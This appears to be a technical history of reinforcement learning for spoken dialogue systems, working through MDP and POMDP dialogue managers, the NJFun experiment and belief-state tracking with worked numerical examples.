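# Reinforcement learning for dialogue systems before large language models

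## How dialogue systems worked and what reinforcement learning added

A spoken dialogue system is a computer program that people talk to. Callers use such systems to check a bank balance, look up an airline gate or ask about a train. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) reported analysts' estimates that the market was worth billions of dollars a year. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical score and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Researchers applied it to dialogue systems from 1997. Normally an expert wrote down what the system should say at each point of a call. The researchers proposed to score whole calls instead, and to let an algorithm find the replies that led to good scores.

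Most of these systems descended from GUS, a 1977 travel-planning program. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* that the program holds a form (a "frame") with blanks ("slots") for the city of origin, destination, date and time. Early commercial versions asked questions until every slot had a value, then looked up the answer in a database and read it out. This design dominated the industry for more than 30 years, and around 2010 it reached phone assistants such as Apple's Siri.

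### One request, step by step

Suppose a caller rings a travel line to book a flight. Speech recognition converts the sound into a ranked list of guesses at the words, each with a confidence score. In Williams's example, the top guess is "Book a flight to Austin" (0.80), and a lower-ranked guess is "Need a flight to Boston" (0.05). Language understanding then reduces each guess to a dialogue act, which keeps the function and content of the utterance but drops the wording. These two guesses become flight(to=austin) and flight(to=boston).

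The dialogue manager then updates its record of the conversation (which slots have values and how often the system has asked for each) and selects a reply, again as a dialogue act, such as confirm(flight(to=austin)). Language generation turns the act into a sentence, such as "So you want to fly to Austin, is that right?", and the speech output component plays it using recorded prompts, a synthetic voice or both. The cycle repeats when the caller answers.

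Researchers applied reinforcement learning to the dialogue manager. Paek (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, explains that the manager selects actions based on observed events and inferred beliefs, and that application developers previously chose these actions.

### The flowchart and its troubles

Developers usually designed a dialogue system as a flowchart. *Online reinforcement learning for spoken dialogue systems*, by Putois, Laroche and Bretier, reports that most industrial developers drew theirs in a graphical tool. Each box held something for the system to say, and each arrow carried a condition, typically on what the speech recogniser returned and with what confidence. Jurafsky and Martin give a common scheme with three confidence thresholds. Below the lowest, the system rejects the answer and apologises. Between the lowest and the middle, it asks outright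 ("Is that correct?"). Between the middle and the highest, it includes the value in its next question ("When do you want to travel to Shanghai?"), so that the caller can object if it is wrong. Above the highest, it moves on without confirming.

Speech recognition errors made those thresholds hard to choose. In *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) put word error rates at 15 to 30 percent in many real settings, such as public spaces and cars, and called flowchart systems expensive to build and often fragile. In figures Williams published from AT&T's commercial systems, a recogniser for "yes" and "no" was right 99.8 percent of the time when callers kept to the words it could handle. But 7.7 percent of the input fell outside those words, for example when callers hesitated, changed the subject or talked to a colleague, which reduced overall accuracy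 to 92.1 percent. For a question about city and state, with some 30,000 possible answers, overall accuracy was 77.6 percent. Confidence scores were only a partial solution, because any threshold accepted some errors and rejected some correct answers.

A single recognition error could ruin a call. Williams reproduces a conversation with the CMU Communicator, a travel system, in which the system asked for the caller's full name and the recogniser returned "Athens in Akron". The system then asked whether the caller meant Athens in Georgia or Athens in Greece. When the caller said "Neither", it repeated the question. The caller gave in and said Georgia, was offered a flight from Athens, asked to start over, and named Hamilton, Ontario as the departure city, which the recogniser turned into "Hilton Ontario". A designer could make the system confirm "Athens" before moving on, require higher confidence,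 or ignore city names when it has asked for the caller's name. But each patch affects later parts of the call in ways the designer has to foresee.

Williams estimates that designers can consider about 100 or 1,000 dialogue situations, while a practical system can have 10 billion or more possible actions. He also grants that careful handwork was good enough for certain commercial applications. But designers working by hand could not compare many alternatives. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2000), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, built NJFun, a telephone service for finding things to do in New Jersey. They counted 42 situations in which the system had two reasonable moves. In some, the choice was between an open question and a narrow one, and in the others it was whether to ask for confirmation. That gives 2^42 possible designs, or over four trillion. The traditional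 method was to build a few complete versions, test them on human callers and compare the results, so a typical experiment covered only a handful of designs. Designers could not rely on settled opinion either, because they disagreed about both kinds of choice. Some callers even liked unnecessary confirmations, which reassured them that the system was following.

### The vocabulary, on one booking

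Reinforcement learning requires representing the conversation in a particular form that includes rewards. For a caller who wants a ticket to Boston, the rewards could be those Williams uses for a toy booking system: +10 for printing the right ticket, −10 for printing the wrong one, and −1 for every question.

| State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Destination unknown | ask(destination) | −1 |
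| Destination recognised as Boston, unconfirmed | confirm(destination=Boston) | −1 |
| Destination confirmed as Boston | print-ticket(to=Boston) | +10 |

The state summarizes everything so far that bears on the next choice. An action is something the system can do, here a dialogue act. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, so a hand-drawn flowchart is also a policy. Each action brings a reward. The −1 is a turn penalty, which favours short calls, and the +10 is a success bonus. The return is the sum of rewards over the dialogue, in this case 8.

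Many researchers discount later rewards by multiplying them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the rewards for the same call add up to −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. Discounting matters little in short dialogues. Singh and colleagues found that reasonable values of γ all led to the same policy for NJFun, and they kept γ at 1.

The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. The system can decide whether to confirm by comparing the Q-values of its options. Suppose the recogniser is right about Boston with probability p, and assume that the system always understands the caller's "yes" or "no" and that asking a second time always works. Printing the ticket at once then has a Q-value of 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. Confirming brings a reward of −1, followed by +10 if Boston was right, or by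 a total of 9 after one more question if it was wrong, so its Q-value is 8 + p. At p = 0.8, the Q-value is 6 for printing and 8.8 for confirming, so the system should confirm. Printing has the higher Q-value only when p exceeds 18/19, about 95 percent.

The rewards now determine the threshold that a designer would otherwise have guessed. Raising the penalty for a wrong ticket from 10 to 100 raises the threshold to about 99 percent. The system still depends on the designer's judgement, but the designer now chooses three numbers instead of drawing a diagram. If those numbers are badly chosen, the policy will behave badly in ways that nobody specified.

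In longer dialogues nobody does this by hand. When every later move is the best available, the Q-values satisfy a recursive equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, the sum runs over possible next states, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in each. Singh and colleagues estimated each probability as the fraction of times the call moved to s′ after the system took action a in state s. An algorithm then starts with rough Q-values and repeatedly recomputes each from the Q-values of possible next states until they stop changing. The learned policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

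On-policy methods learn from dialogues held under the policy being trained, so they need fresh conversations as the policy changes. Off-policy methods can use dialogues that a different policy produced. NJFun's training version picked at random between the two permitted moves at each of its 42 decision points, and its builders computed the best policy afterwards from the logs. Off-policy learning needs fewer new conversations, but it depends on variety in the logs, since nobody can estimate the value of a move that the system never tried. On-policy learning can take far more calls than most laboratories could get from people. Young and colleagues give a figure of about 100,000 dialogues for one widely used method, and this demand led to interest in simulated callers.

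That method belongs to the policy-gradient family, which adjusts the numerical weights θ of the policy directly:

∇R(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σ Σ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · Q(s, a)

Summing the formula over every turn of N sampled dialogues gives the change in the weights that raises the expected return R(θ) most steeply. This change raises the probability of an action a in state s more when its Q-value is higher.

### Bookings and chit-chat

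Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a dialogue system can earn one by making the right booking. Researchers call a system task-oriented when its user has a definite job to do, and they can measure how often it books the right flight or puts the right event in the calendar. This check can be mechanical. For example, Singh and colleagues assigned each test caller a task, such as finding a morning wine tasting near Lambertville, and scored the call +1 if NJFun queried its database with exactly the details in the assignment and −1 otherwise.

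Chit-chat, or open-domain conversation, has no clear test of success that could supply a reward. Ni, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems*, compare two exchanges. In one, the user wants an expensive Thai restaurant in Madrid, and a restaurant database can show whether the answer is correct. In the other, the user says "I love the grilled fish so much!" and the system replies that it is a famous Chinese dish. Dozens of other replies would have been as good, and no database lookup can rank them. A single product can involve both kinds of conversation. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey on Dialogue Systems*, cite a finding that nearly 80 percent of utterances in an online shopping setting were chit-chat. To apply reinforcement learning to chit-chat, researchers had to write a reward themselves, learn one from examples or ask people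 to provide one.

### From dialogue acts to words

The systems described so far choose among dialogue acts and leave the wording to another component. A seq2seq (sequence-to-sequence) model does without the acts. It is a neural network in two parts. The encoder reads the user's message word by word and compresses it into a list of numbers, the context vector c. The decoder then writes the reply one word at a time, and at each step assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given c and the words already written. The probability of a whole reply y₁, y₂, y₃ … is the product

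p(y₁ | c) · p(y₂ | c, y₁) · p(y₃ | c, y₁, y₂) · …

and training raises this product for the replies that people actually gave in large collections of conversations, for instance from Twitter. (A later refinement, attention, gives the decoder a different context vector for each word, weighted towards the relevant parts of the message.) The method needs little handwork and no slots. It also has no notion of a good conversation beyond resemblance to the training data, and Ni and colleagues report that such models tend to produce dull replies that sometimes lack coherence.

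Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a text generator with a reward based on people's judgements. It starts with a language model, a network already trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word. The model produces several replies to the same prompt, and people mark which they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns from those choices to give preferred replies higher scores. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce replies that score higher, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model's word probabilities. In the terms of the booking example, the state is the conversation plus the words written so far, an action is the next word or word fragment, and the reward typically arrives when the reply is complete. That reward is a prediction of human approval and includes no equivalent of checking the ticket.

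### From 1997 to 2019

Young and colleagues credit Levin and Pieraccini with the idea of treating dialogue management as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice in which the current state is known and is enough to predict what happens next. Their 1997 work used the example of a system that only had to obtain a day and a month. *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), which they wrote with Eckert, makes the full case that dialogue design is an optimisation problem.

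An MDP treats the recognised words as correct, though, and recognisers made mistakes. *Spoken Dialog Management for Robots* (Roy, Pineau and Thrun, 2000) used a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the user's intention is hidden and the system keeps a probability for each possible intention. The POMDP manager made fewer mistakes than an MDP manager under the same noise. POMDPs became the main line of research for the next decade.

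Neural networks changed the field from about 2015, when sequence-to-sequence chatbots appeared. Jurafsky and Martin cite 2016 work that simulated conversations between two chatbots and rewarded responses that were coherent and easy to answer, and a 2017 task-oriented system that combined a neural network with reinforcement learning. From 2019, researchers applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to large pretrained language models.

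## Writing a dialogue as a Markov decision process

Before an algorithm can search for a good policy, someone must define numerically what makes a dialogue good. In *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert proposed a single objective that combines whatever matters for the application. In the lecture slides *Dialogue Systems*, Barzilay (2004) writes this objective as a weighted sum of costs, which can include call length, database queries and user satisfaction. The best policy minimises the expected total cost, which is equivalent to maximising the return because a cost is a reward with its sign reversed.

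Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert also claimed that states, actions and a policy are enough to describe any dialogue system. To turn such a description into an MDP they needed two further assumptions, which limit how much the past can matter:

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, everything earlier) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

P(cₜ | sₜ, aₜ, everything earlier) = P(cₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the system's action and cₜ is the cost of that step. Given sₜ and aₜ, earlier turns do not help predict the next state.

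### A day and a month

One teaching example is a system that has to obtain a date by asking for a day and a month. The state consists of these two values. *Dialogue and Conversational Agents*, a textbook chapter that works through the example, gives 411 states: 366 complete dates, 31 states with a day but no month, 12 with a month but no day, a start state and an end state. The system has four actions: ask for the day, ask for the month, ask for the whole date, or submit the form and close the call.

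Each interaction costs w_i, and closing counts as one. Each wrong value costs w_e and each empty slot costs w_f. Let p₁ be the probability that the recogniser gets a value wrong after a narrow question ("Which month?"), and p₂ the same probability after the open question ("Which date?"). Normally p₂ is higher, because the recogniser has to allow for more possible answers. With w_i = 1 and w_e = w_f = 5, three strategies compare as follows:

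| Strategy | Expected cost | p₁ = 0.1, p₂ = 0.3 | p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close at once | w_i + 2w_f | 11 | 11 |
| Ask one open question, then close | 2w_i + 2p₂w_e | 5 | 11.5 |
| Ask two narrow questions, then close | 3w_i + 2p₁w_e | 4 | 12 |

With the better recogniser, the second narrow question adds 1 to the cost of the call and saves 2 in expected errors. In general the narrow questions beat the open one when p₂ − p₁ exceeds w_i/2w_e, which is 0.1 for these weights. (Both the slides and the textbook chapter print the subtraction the wrong way round.)

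With the bad recogniser, the lowest-cost strategy is to close the dialogue at once, without asking anything. This is true whenever p₁ is above 0.8 and p₂ is above 0.9. These weights make a wrong value exactly as bad as a missing one, so there is little point in asking questions whose answers will nearly always be misrecognised. A designer who finds this unacceptable has to change the weights. If w_f is 10, closing at once has a cost of 21, and asking questions becomes the better strategy again.

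An algorithm can work backwards from the end of a dialogue to find the best strategy without listing every one. With the better recogniser, once two narrow questions have filled both slots, closing costs 1 plus an expected 1 for errors, or 2. One step earlier, with only the day filled, asking for the month costs 1 + 2 = 3, while closing costs 1 + 5 + 0.5 = 6.5, so the system should ask. At the start, asking for the day costs 1 + 3 = 4, the open question costs 1 + 4 = 5 and closing costs 11, so it should ask for the day first. This calculation uses the recursive equation for Q-values, with costs in place of rewards and a minimum in place of the maximum. Real dialogues can return to an earlier state, for instance when the system repeats a question, so there may be no fixed last step to work back from. Value iteration avoids the need for one by recomputing the Q-values repeatedly.

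That calculation relied on how the system obtained the date, which the 411 states don't record. Closing on "3 March" has a cost of 2 if the date came from two narrow questions and 4 if it came from the open question, which produces more errors. The state is "3 March" in both cases, so the cost depends on something earlier in the call and the second assumption fails.

Suppose an algorithm learns from logged calls split evenly between the two strategies. It will estimate the cost of closing on a complete date as the average, 3. Its estimated total cost will then be 4 for the open question and 5 for the two narrow questions, so it will pick the worse strategy. It will choose the open question however error-prone that question is, because it assigns both strategies the same error cost and the open question takes one turn fewer.

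The designer can fix this by recording in the state which question filled each slot. Penalizing expected errors when the system asks the question would also work. The state can leave out the date itself, because the system should treat 3 March and 9 June alike. Six states would be enough: nothing filled, day only, month only, both filled from narrow questions, both filled from the open question, and finished.

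### An air-travel system with a simulated caller

Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert applied the method to a larger problem, helping a caller find a flight. *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Frampton and Lemon, 2009) describes the set-up. The system could ask an open question, ask about one slot (such as the airline), query the database, present the results, ask the caller to give up a constraint ("Do you mind considering other airlines?") or close the dialogue. The state held the status of the slots, the number of flights retrieved and whether the system had presented any. The objective added up the number of turns, the number of records retrieved, a presentation cost and a measure of success. The presentation cost was near zero for a few flights and rose steeply beyond a limit, because callers don't want to hear a long list of flights read out over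 the telephone.

The caller was a program that drew its replies at random from a set of probabilities, such as the chance of volunteering two values after the greeting, and kept the same destination throughout a call. Recordings of air-travel dialogues could show how many values callers volunteer at the start, and which ones. They could not show how callers respond to the system's questions, because the recorded system never took the initiative, so the researchers set the probabilities for those responses by intuition.

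Over tens of thousands of simulated calls, the algorithm estimated the cost of each action from the total costs of the calls in which the system had taken it. It explored 111 states and learned a policy that a sensible designer might have written. The system greets the caller, asks questions until it has an origin, a destination and an airline, and then queries the database. If no flight matches, it asks the caller to relax the airline or the departure time. If too many match, it asks for another constraint. The policy is obviously inefficient because it keeps collecting all three values even when at most one flight fits what the caller has already said.

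Frampton and Lemon call the evaluation unsatisfactory. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert reported no average score for the learned policy and did not compare it with any other policy, handwritten or random. They tested it only on the simulated caller used to train it. The simulation contained no recognition errors and counted a call as successful if the system presented any flights at all. The experiment therefore did not test the trade-off between open and narrow questions that motivates the day-and-month example. It does show that an algorithm can learn a coherent dialogue policy from a list of costs.

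### NJFun, step by step

Singh and colleagues trained NJFun, their telephone guide to New Jersey, on real callers. Walker and two co-authors had already done this with a telephone email system, but that system had a choice of action in only 13 states. Human callers are expensive, so Singh's team could expect only a few hundred calls. They made almost every design decision to keep the model small enough for that amount of data.

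They began with the state. NJFun needed three facts from a caller: an activity, a location and a time of day. To run the call, it kept a record of 14 variables, which included the values themselves. For learning, a handwritten procedure compressed that record into seven features:

- whether the system had greeted the caller
- which of the three facts it was working on
- the recogniser's confidence in the value (low, medium or high) or, after a confirmation question, whether the recogniser had heard "yes" or "no"
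- whether it had a value for that fact
- how many times it had asked
- whether the recogniser had been listening for one kind of answer or for anything
- whether there had been trouble earlier in the call

Only 62 combinations could occur. The states omit the values, for the same reason that the exact date is irrelevant in the day-and-month example. The sixth feature records what kind of question produced the value, which the 411 states did not record.

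The builders then restricted the actions. They fixed the action in 20 of the 62 states and allowed two in each of the other 42. By their listing, 12 of these choices concerned how to ask and 30 concerned whether to confirm. The first choice in every call was between "How may I help you?" and a request to name an activity from a list. When NJFun had to repeat a question, it could listen for only that answer or invite the caller to add the other facts as well. Singh and colleagues explicitly ruled out saying goodbye at the start of a call, which they noted had been possible in the simulations of Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert. The restriction also protected callers, because the training system would choose at random and any sequence of choices had to make sense to them.

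Fifty-four AT&T employees with no connection to the project then called the system to carry out six tasks each, producing 311 complete dialogues. The random choices kept the data balanced (155 calls opened with the narrow greeting and 156 with the open one), and only eight states, all near the end of a call, were visited fewer than ten times. The builders estimated the MDP by counting transitions between states in the logs, then used value iteration to compute the policy.

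The learned policy opens with "How may I help you?" and becomes more directive if it has to repeat a question. If the activity is still missing, NJFun accepts only an activity in reply. If the location is missing, it generally lets the caller give the time too. It confirms values mainly when the recogniser's confidence is low, but the confidence level at which it stops confirming depends on which of the three facts is involved, the type of question and any earlier trouble. Singh and colleagues remark that they would not have predicted how the system narrows its questions.

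In one call under this policy, the caller says "I'd like to find um winetasting in Lambertville in the morning", and the recogniser returns all three facts with high confidence. NJFun accepts the activity without asking the caller to confirm it. It then moves to the location, in a state that records high confidence and no earlier trouble, and asks "Did you say you are interested in Lambertville?" It confirms the time in the same way, then queries the database and reads out the name of a winery. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is 1.

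### Did NJFun improve?

Another 21 employees tried the finished system on the same tasks, in 124 complete dialogues. The table compares these with the 311 training dialogues. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two systems were equally good. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure (range) | Random policy | Learned policy | p-value |
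|---|---|---|---|
| Exact completion, the reward (−1 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.274 | 0.059 |
| Completion with partial credit (−1 to 3) | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Correctness of the database query (0 to 3) | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
| Caller's rating: good, so-so or bad (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| "Easy to find the place that I wanted" (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| "I knew what I could say" (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
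| "NJFun understood what I said" (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| Would use it regularly (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

Exact completion rose from 52 to 64 percent of calls. The algorithm had optimised only this measure, and the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Singh and colleagues report the p-value and describe values of this size as indicating a trend, though they call the improvement significant in their closing discussion. The two measures that did reach significance are closely related to the reward. Both score the database query, with partial credit when NJFun left a fact blank instead of getting it wrong.

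None of the callers' own judgements changed significantly. Three of the five averages fell slightly and two rose. On all five, fewer callers chose the extreme answers than with the random version. The researchers had no firm explanation for this. Task completion improved by twelve percentage points, which seems large enough for callers to notice, but they may not have known whether the task had succeeded by the researchers' strict standard. With 21 test callers, the study could also have missed a modest change in opinion.

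The gain was also uneven. Completion fell from 66 to 55 percent on the first two tasks, which was not a significant change, but rose from 46 to 69 percent on the last four (p < 0.001). Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy suited people who had learned how to talk to the system, since most of the training calls came from people who had already called twice. This is plausible, but everybody did the tasks in the same order, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of experience from differences between the tasks. If the explanation is right, a service whose callers ring only once would need a different policy.

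A random policy is also a weak baseline. The builders could not agree on the best handwritten design, and testing several live would have meant returning to the slow method they wanted to replace. Instead, they used the training logs to compare policies. In some calls, the random choices happened to match a given fixed policy from beginning to end, and the average reward on those calls is a fair estimate of how that policy would do. For four common designs, the averages lay between −0.60 and −0.08. A fifth, which always asks open questions and always confirms, averaged 0.27 over 11 calls. The learned policy averaged 0.67 over 12 calls. Its lead was significant or nearly significant over the first four designs, but not over the fifth (p = 0.30).

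Even that comparison is biased toward the learned policy, because the algorithm chose it using the same calls. With new callers it averaged 0.274, almost the same as the estimate for the simple policy of asking open questions and always confirming. That estimate came from only 11 calls, and nobody tested the simple policy live, so it might have done better or worse. The experiment therefore does not establish that NJFun's learned policy beat the best simple rule a designer could have written.

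The estimated MDP also overestimated the learned policy's performance. It gave the policy a value of 0.534, equivalent to completing about 77 percent of calls, but NJFun completed 64 percent. Singh and colleagues had checked the model by drawing 1,000 policies at random and comparing the MDP's value for each with the average reward on matching calls. The correlation was 0.31, or 0.50 for policies with more than ten matching calls, and the fitted line had a slope close to 1, so the model was roughly right for a policy picked at random. But the learned policy was the one with the highest estimate out of four trillion, and the highest of many noisy estimates is likely to be too high. That probably explains part of the gap, along with the change of callers.

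### What the designers decided and what the state left out

People made every choice except the 42 that the algorithm settled. They picked the reward and the seven features, divided the confidence scores into three bands, wrote every prompt, fixed the order of the questions, limited each question to two attempts, and decided how NJFun would present its results. Frampton and Lemon call the result of such learning a "partial strategy", in contrast to the "full strategy" that a system can learn when a simulated caller supplies as many dialogues as it needs. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no general method for reducing a dialogue to a manageable number of states, and they list the automatic choice of states and rewards as future work.

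The features matter so much because, under the Markov assumption, the policy cannot take into account anything the state omits. NJFun's state reduced all earlier trouble to a single yes-or-no feature and left out the average recognition score over the call. As a result, a caller the system had barely understood on the first question could end up in the same state as one it had misheard repeatedly, and the system would treat them the same way.

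In *The Markov Assumption in Spoken Dialogue Management*, Paek and Chickering argue that the assumption fits badly with what linguists know about conversation, in which people build up shared knowledge that affects everything they say later. The usual reply is that a designer can add the relevant history to the state, but they answer that designers mostly do not know in advance which parts are relevant, so this replaces one assumption with another. They also point out that an MDP's probabilities are fixed. That may be reasonable for a service with many callers, whose differences average out, but someone who uses the same system every day may change their habits or lose patience.

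Researchers tested the Markov assumption on voice commands for a web browser. A speech synthesiser spoke the commands in varied voices with added noise. The system could carry out the most likely command, ask for confirmation, ask for a repetition, ignore the sound or give up. The reward was 100 for the right outcome and −100 for the wrong one, with 75 deducted for each request to confirm or repeat. The researchers logged every feature they could and let an algorithm select the useful ones. Models built on the Markov assumption received less reward than a model that predicted the total reward from features accumulated over the whole exchange. The exchanges lasted at most three utterances, so the result may not extend to longer calls with human speakers. Still, if history mattered within three utterances, there is little reason to expect it to matter less over ten.

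An MDP also requires the system to know which state it is in. NJFun's third feature takes the value "confirmed" when the recogniser returns "yes", whether or not the caller said it. If the recogniser got both the town and the answer to the confirmation question wrong, NJFun's state would record the town as confirmed, and the system would query the database for the wrong place. Singh and colleagues acknowledged that part of the true situation might be hidden from their model, and pointed to the POMDP work of Roy, Pineau and Thrun.

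## POMDP dialogue managers for unreliable speech recognition

An MDP dialogue manager relies on a single guess about what the caller said. If the recogniser returns "Austin" when the caller said "Boston", the state can mark Austin as doubtful, as NJFun's confidence bands did, but it does not include other cities the caller might have said.

A POMDP manager assigns a probability to every possible dialogue state and updates these probabilities after each turn. Together they form the belief state, which the policy uses to choose an action. Young and colleagues think that Roy, Pineau and Thrun (2000) were the first to use a POMDP for spoken dialogue. Researchers working on MDPs already knew about POMDPs, which are more general, but the computation looked impossible for any realistic system.

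### Three weak results for "Boston"

Suppose a travel line serves Boston, Austin and Denver, and a caller is equally likely to want any of them. The system asks for the destination, and the recogniser returns "Boston" with low confidence. Suppose also that this weak result turns up half the time when the caller did say Boston, and a quarter of the time when the caller named another city. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Boston is now

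(1/3 × 0.5) / (1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.25) = 0.50

If the system asks again and gets the same weak result, the probability rises to 0.67, and a third such result raises it to 0.80. Each result is twice as likely if Boston is right as if it is wrong, so each one doubles the odds, from 2 to 1 against before the first answer to 4 to 1 in favour after the third. A flowchart with a rejection threshold would have discarded all three answers.

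The system still should not print the ticket. With the booking rewards of +10, −10 and −1, printing has a higher expected reward than confirming only when the probability exceeds 18/19, or about 0.95. Three more weak results would raise it to 0.97, but getting them would take three questions, while confirming takes only one.

This calculation treats each result as independent evidence. Williams explicitly assumes that the recogniser's output depends only on what the caller has just said. If the recogniser transcribes one caller's "Austin" as "Boston" every time, perhaps because of an accent, the later results add almost no information and 0.80 is far too high.

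### The full belief update

The destination is only one of the things a system cannot observe. Young and colleagues divide the hidden state into the user's goal g, the dialogue act u that the user actually produced, and the history h of the conversation. After the system takes action a and the recogniser returns o′, the new belief is

b′(g′, u′, h′) = η · P(o′ | u′) · P(u′ | g′, a) · Σ P(g′ | g, a) · Σ P(h′ | g′, u′, h, a) · b(g, h)

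The primes mark values after the action. The outer sum is over earlier goals, and the inner sum is over earlier histories. The constant η scales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

P(o′ | u′) describes recognition errors, such as the 0.5 and 0.25 in the Boston example. P(u′ | g′, a) describes how callers behave. For example, someone who wants Boston and hears "Where are you flying to?" will probably answer "to Boston". P(g′ | g, a) allows for callers who change their minds, though many systems assume they never do. The last factor tracks what has happened so far in the dialogue, such as whether the system has already confirmed a slot.

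The behaviour model can change the recogniser's ranking. In one of Williams's examples, the system has just asked for the destination, and the recogniser scores "to Boston" slightly below an act that would make little sense as a reply. The belief update moves "to Boston" to the top because it fits the question.

The update also uses the whole list of guesses. Williams reports that when the top guess is wrong, the right one appears further down about half the time. A city that comes second on two lists, behind a different wrong city each time, can therefore become the most likely goal. A recogniser estimates the probability of each act given the sound, P(u | o), but the formula uses P(o | u). Designers usually substitute the first for the second, which amounts to treating all acts as equally likely in advance. Williams considers the error small because the behaviour model supplies better information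 about which acts are likely.

A POMDP dialogue manager needs no special procedure to recover from a mistake. When the caller objects, the probability of the leading goal falls and another goal becomes the most likely. In the CMU Communicator call that went wrong over "Athens in Akron", a POMDP manager could have kept some probability on the possibility that the caller had never named a city.

A POMDP dialogue manager depends on its component models, and a belief of 0.80 means an 80 percent chance only if those models are about right. Williams says that developers can fit them to a few hundred dialogues or fewer. Young and colleagues report that developers often set them by hand, because nobody can label large numbers of calls with what each caller wanted.

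### The toy travel task

Williams and Young tested the idea on a very small simulated travel agency. It sells tickets between three cities, so a caller can have six goals (an origin and a different destination). Each state combines the caller's goal with one of 18 things the caller can say, including nothing, and one of nine histories, which record whether each of the two slots is unasked, filled or confirmed. The state also records whether this is the first turn, so there are 6 × 9 × 18 × 2 = 1,944 states. The rewards are the same as in the booking example. The simulated recogniser returns a single guess without a confidence score, and with a fixed probability it replaces what the caller said with something else.

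A POMDP policy has to choose an action for every possible belief. The best achievable return from a belief b satisfies an equation like the one for Q-values:

V(b) = max [ r(b, a) + γ Σ P(o′ | b, a) · V(b′) ]

The maximum is over actions a, r(b, a) is the average reward over the states, weighted by their probabilities, and the sum is over every result the recogniser might return. Each result leads to a different belief b′. Asking a question gives an immediate reward of −1, so it is worthwhile if the beliefs it leads to are sufficiently more valuable.

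Beliefs are continuous, so no program can list them all. With three possible cities, they fill a triangle in which each corner represents certainty about one city. With 1,944 states, they fill a space of 1,943 dimensions. Williams and Young used an algorithm called Perseus, which improves the policy at a sample of beliefs, and found good policies with a sample of 500.

The baseline for the POMDP policy was an MDP policy trained on the same rewards. The MDP manager kept one hypothesis about the caller's goal and revised it with every new recognition result. As the error rate rose, both policies received less reward, but the POMDP's lead over the MDP grew. The POMDP policy had a similar advantage over three handwritten controllers that followed common commercial strategies.

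The comparison with the MDP is more informative than the one with handwritten managers. Paek points out that researchers often score handwritten managers by a reward those managers weren't tuned to maximize, which makes the learned policy look better than it should. Here both learned policies had the same objective, so the growing gap between them comes from how they represented uncertainty. The test still favored the POMDP because its model of callers and errors also generated the test dialogues, so the experiment measures the benefit of using a belief state when the model is correct.

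### Tracking millions of possible goals

Four slots with 1,000 possible values each give 10¹² possible goals and about as many possible user acts. The belief update compares old and new values of both, so Williams estimates that one turn takes around 10⁴⁸ operations. In *Using POMDPs for Dialog Management*, Young explained why exact optimisation was also infeasible and proposed an approximation called the Hidden Information State model. Young, Schatzmann and colleagues described a working version for tourist information in *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management*.

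The Hidden Information State model keeps one probability for each group of goals that the conversation has not yet distinguished, instead of one for each goal. At the start, all goals belong to one group, called a partition. When the caller mentions something that distinguishes between goals in the same partition, the system splits that partition.

Williams illustrates this with a voice dialler, a service that connects callers to people in a directory. After the recogniser returns "Jason", the system has two partitions, one for listings with that first name and one for everybody else. The next list of guesses has "Wilson" at 0.6 and "Williams" at 0.1. The system splits the partitions on each surname and updates their probabilities, which gives 0.62 for Jason Williams and 0.38 for all other Jasons together. Jason Williams comes out ahead, although the recogniser scored Wilson much higher,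 because his prior probability was ten times that of Jason Wilson. The example allows only three partitions at a time, so the system merges everyone not called Jason back into one partition, with a total probability of 0.004.

Merging is necessary because the number of partitions can grow exponentially with the length of the call. Partitions also make it hard to handle a caller who changes their mind, because the method relies on the user's goal staying fixed or changing only in tightly restricted ways.

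The Bayesian Update of Dialogue State system (BUDS) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others, with probabilities attached. In a tourist guide, the kind of food and the part of town might each depend on the type of venue but not on each other. The system can then keep separate probabilities for each slot. For four independent slots with 1,000 possible values each, it would need 4,000 probabilities instead of 10¹².

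This saving requires the network to leave out some real links between slots. For example, Young and colleagues note that their simplified network ignores the fact that most restaurants are in the centre of town. Partitions can represent such links, which matter a good deal for first names and surnames, or for a business and its address. A network handles changing goals better, but its computation grows with the number of values in each slot. By 2010 researchers had begun to combine the two methods, but Williams reports that none could yet handle unlimited values, changing goals and all the links between slots at once.

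### Choosing among a few summary actions

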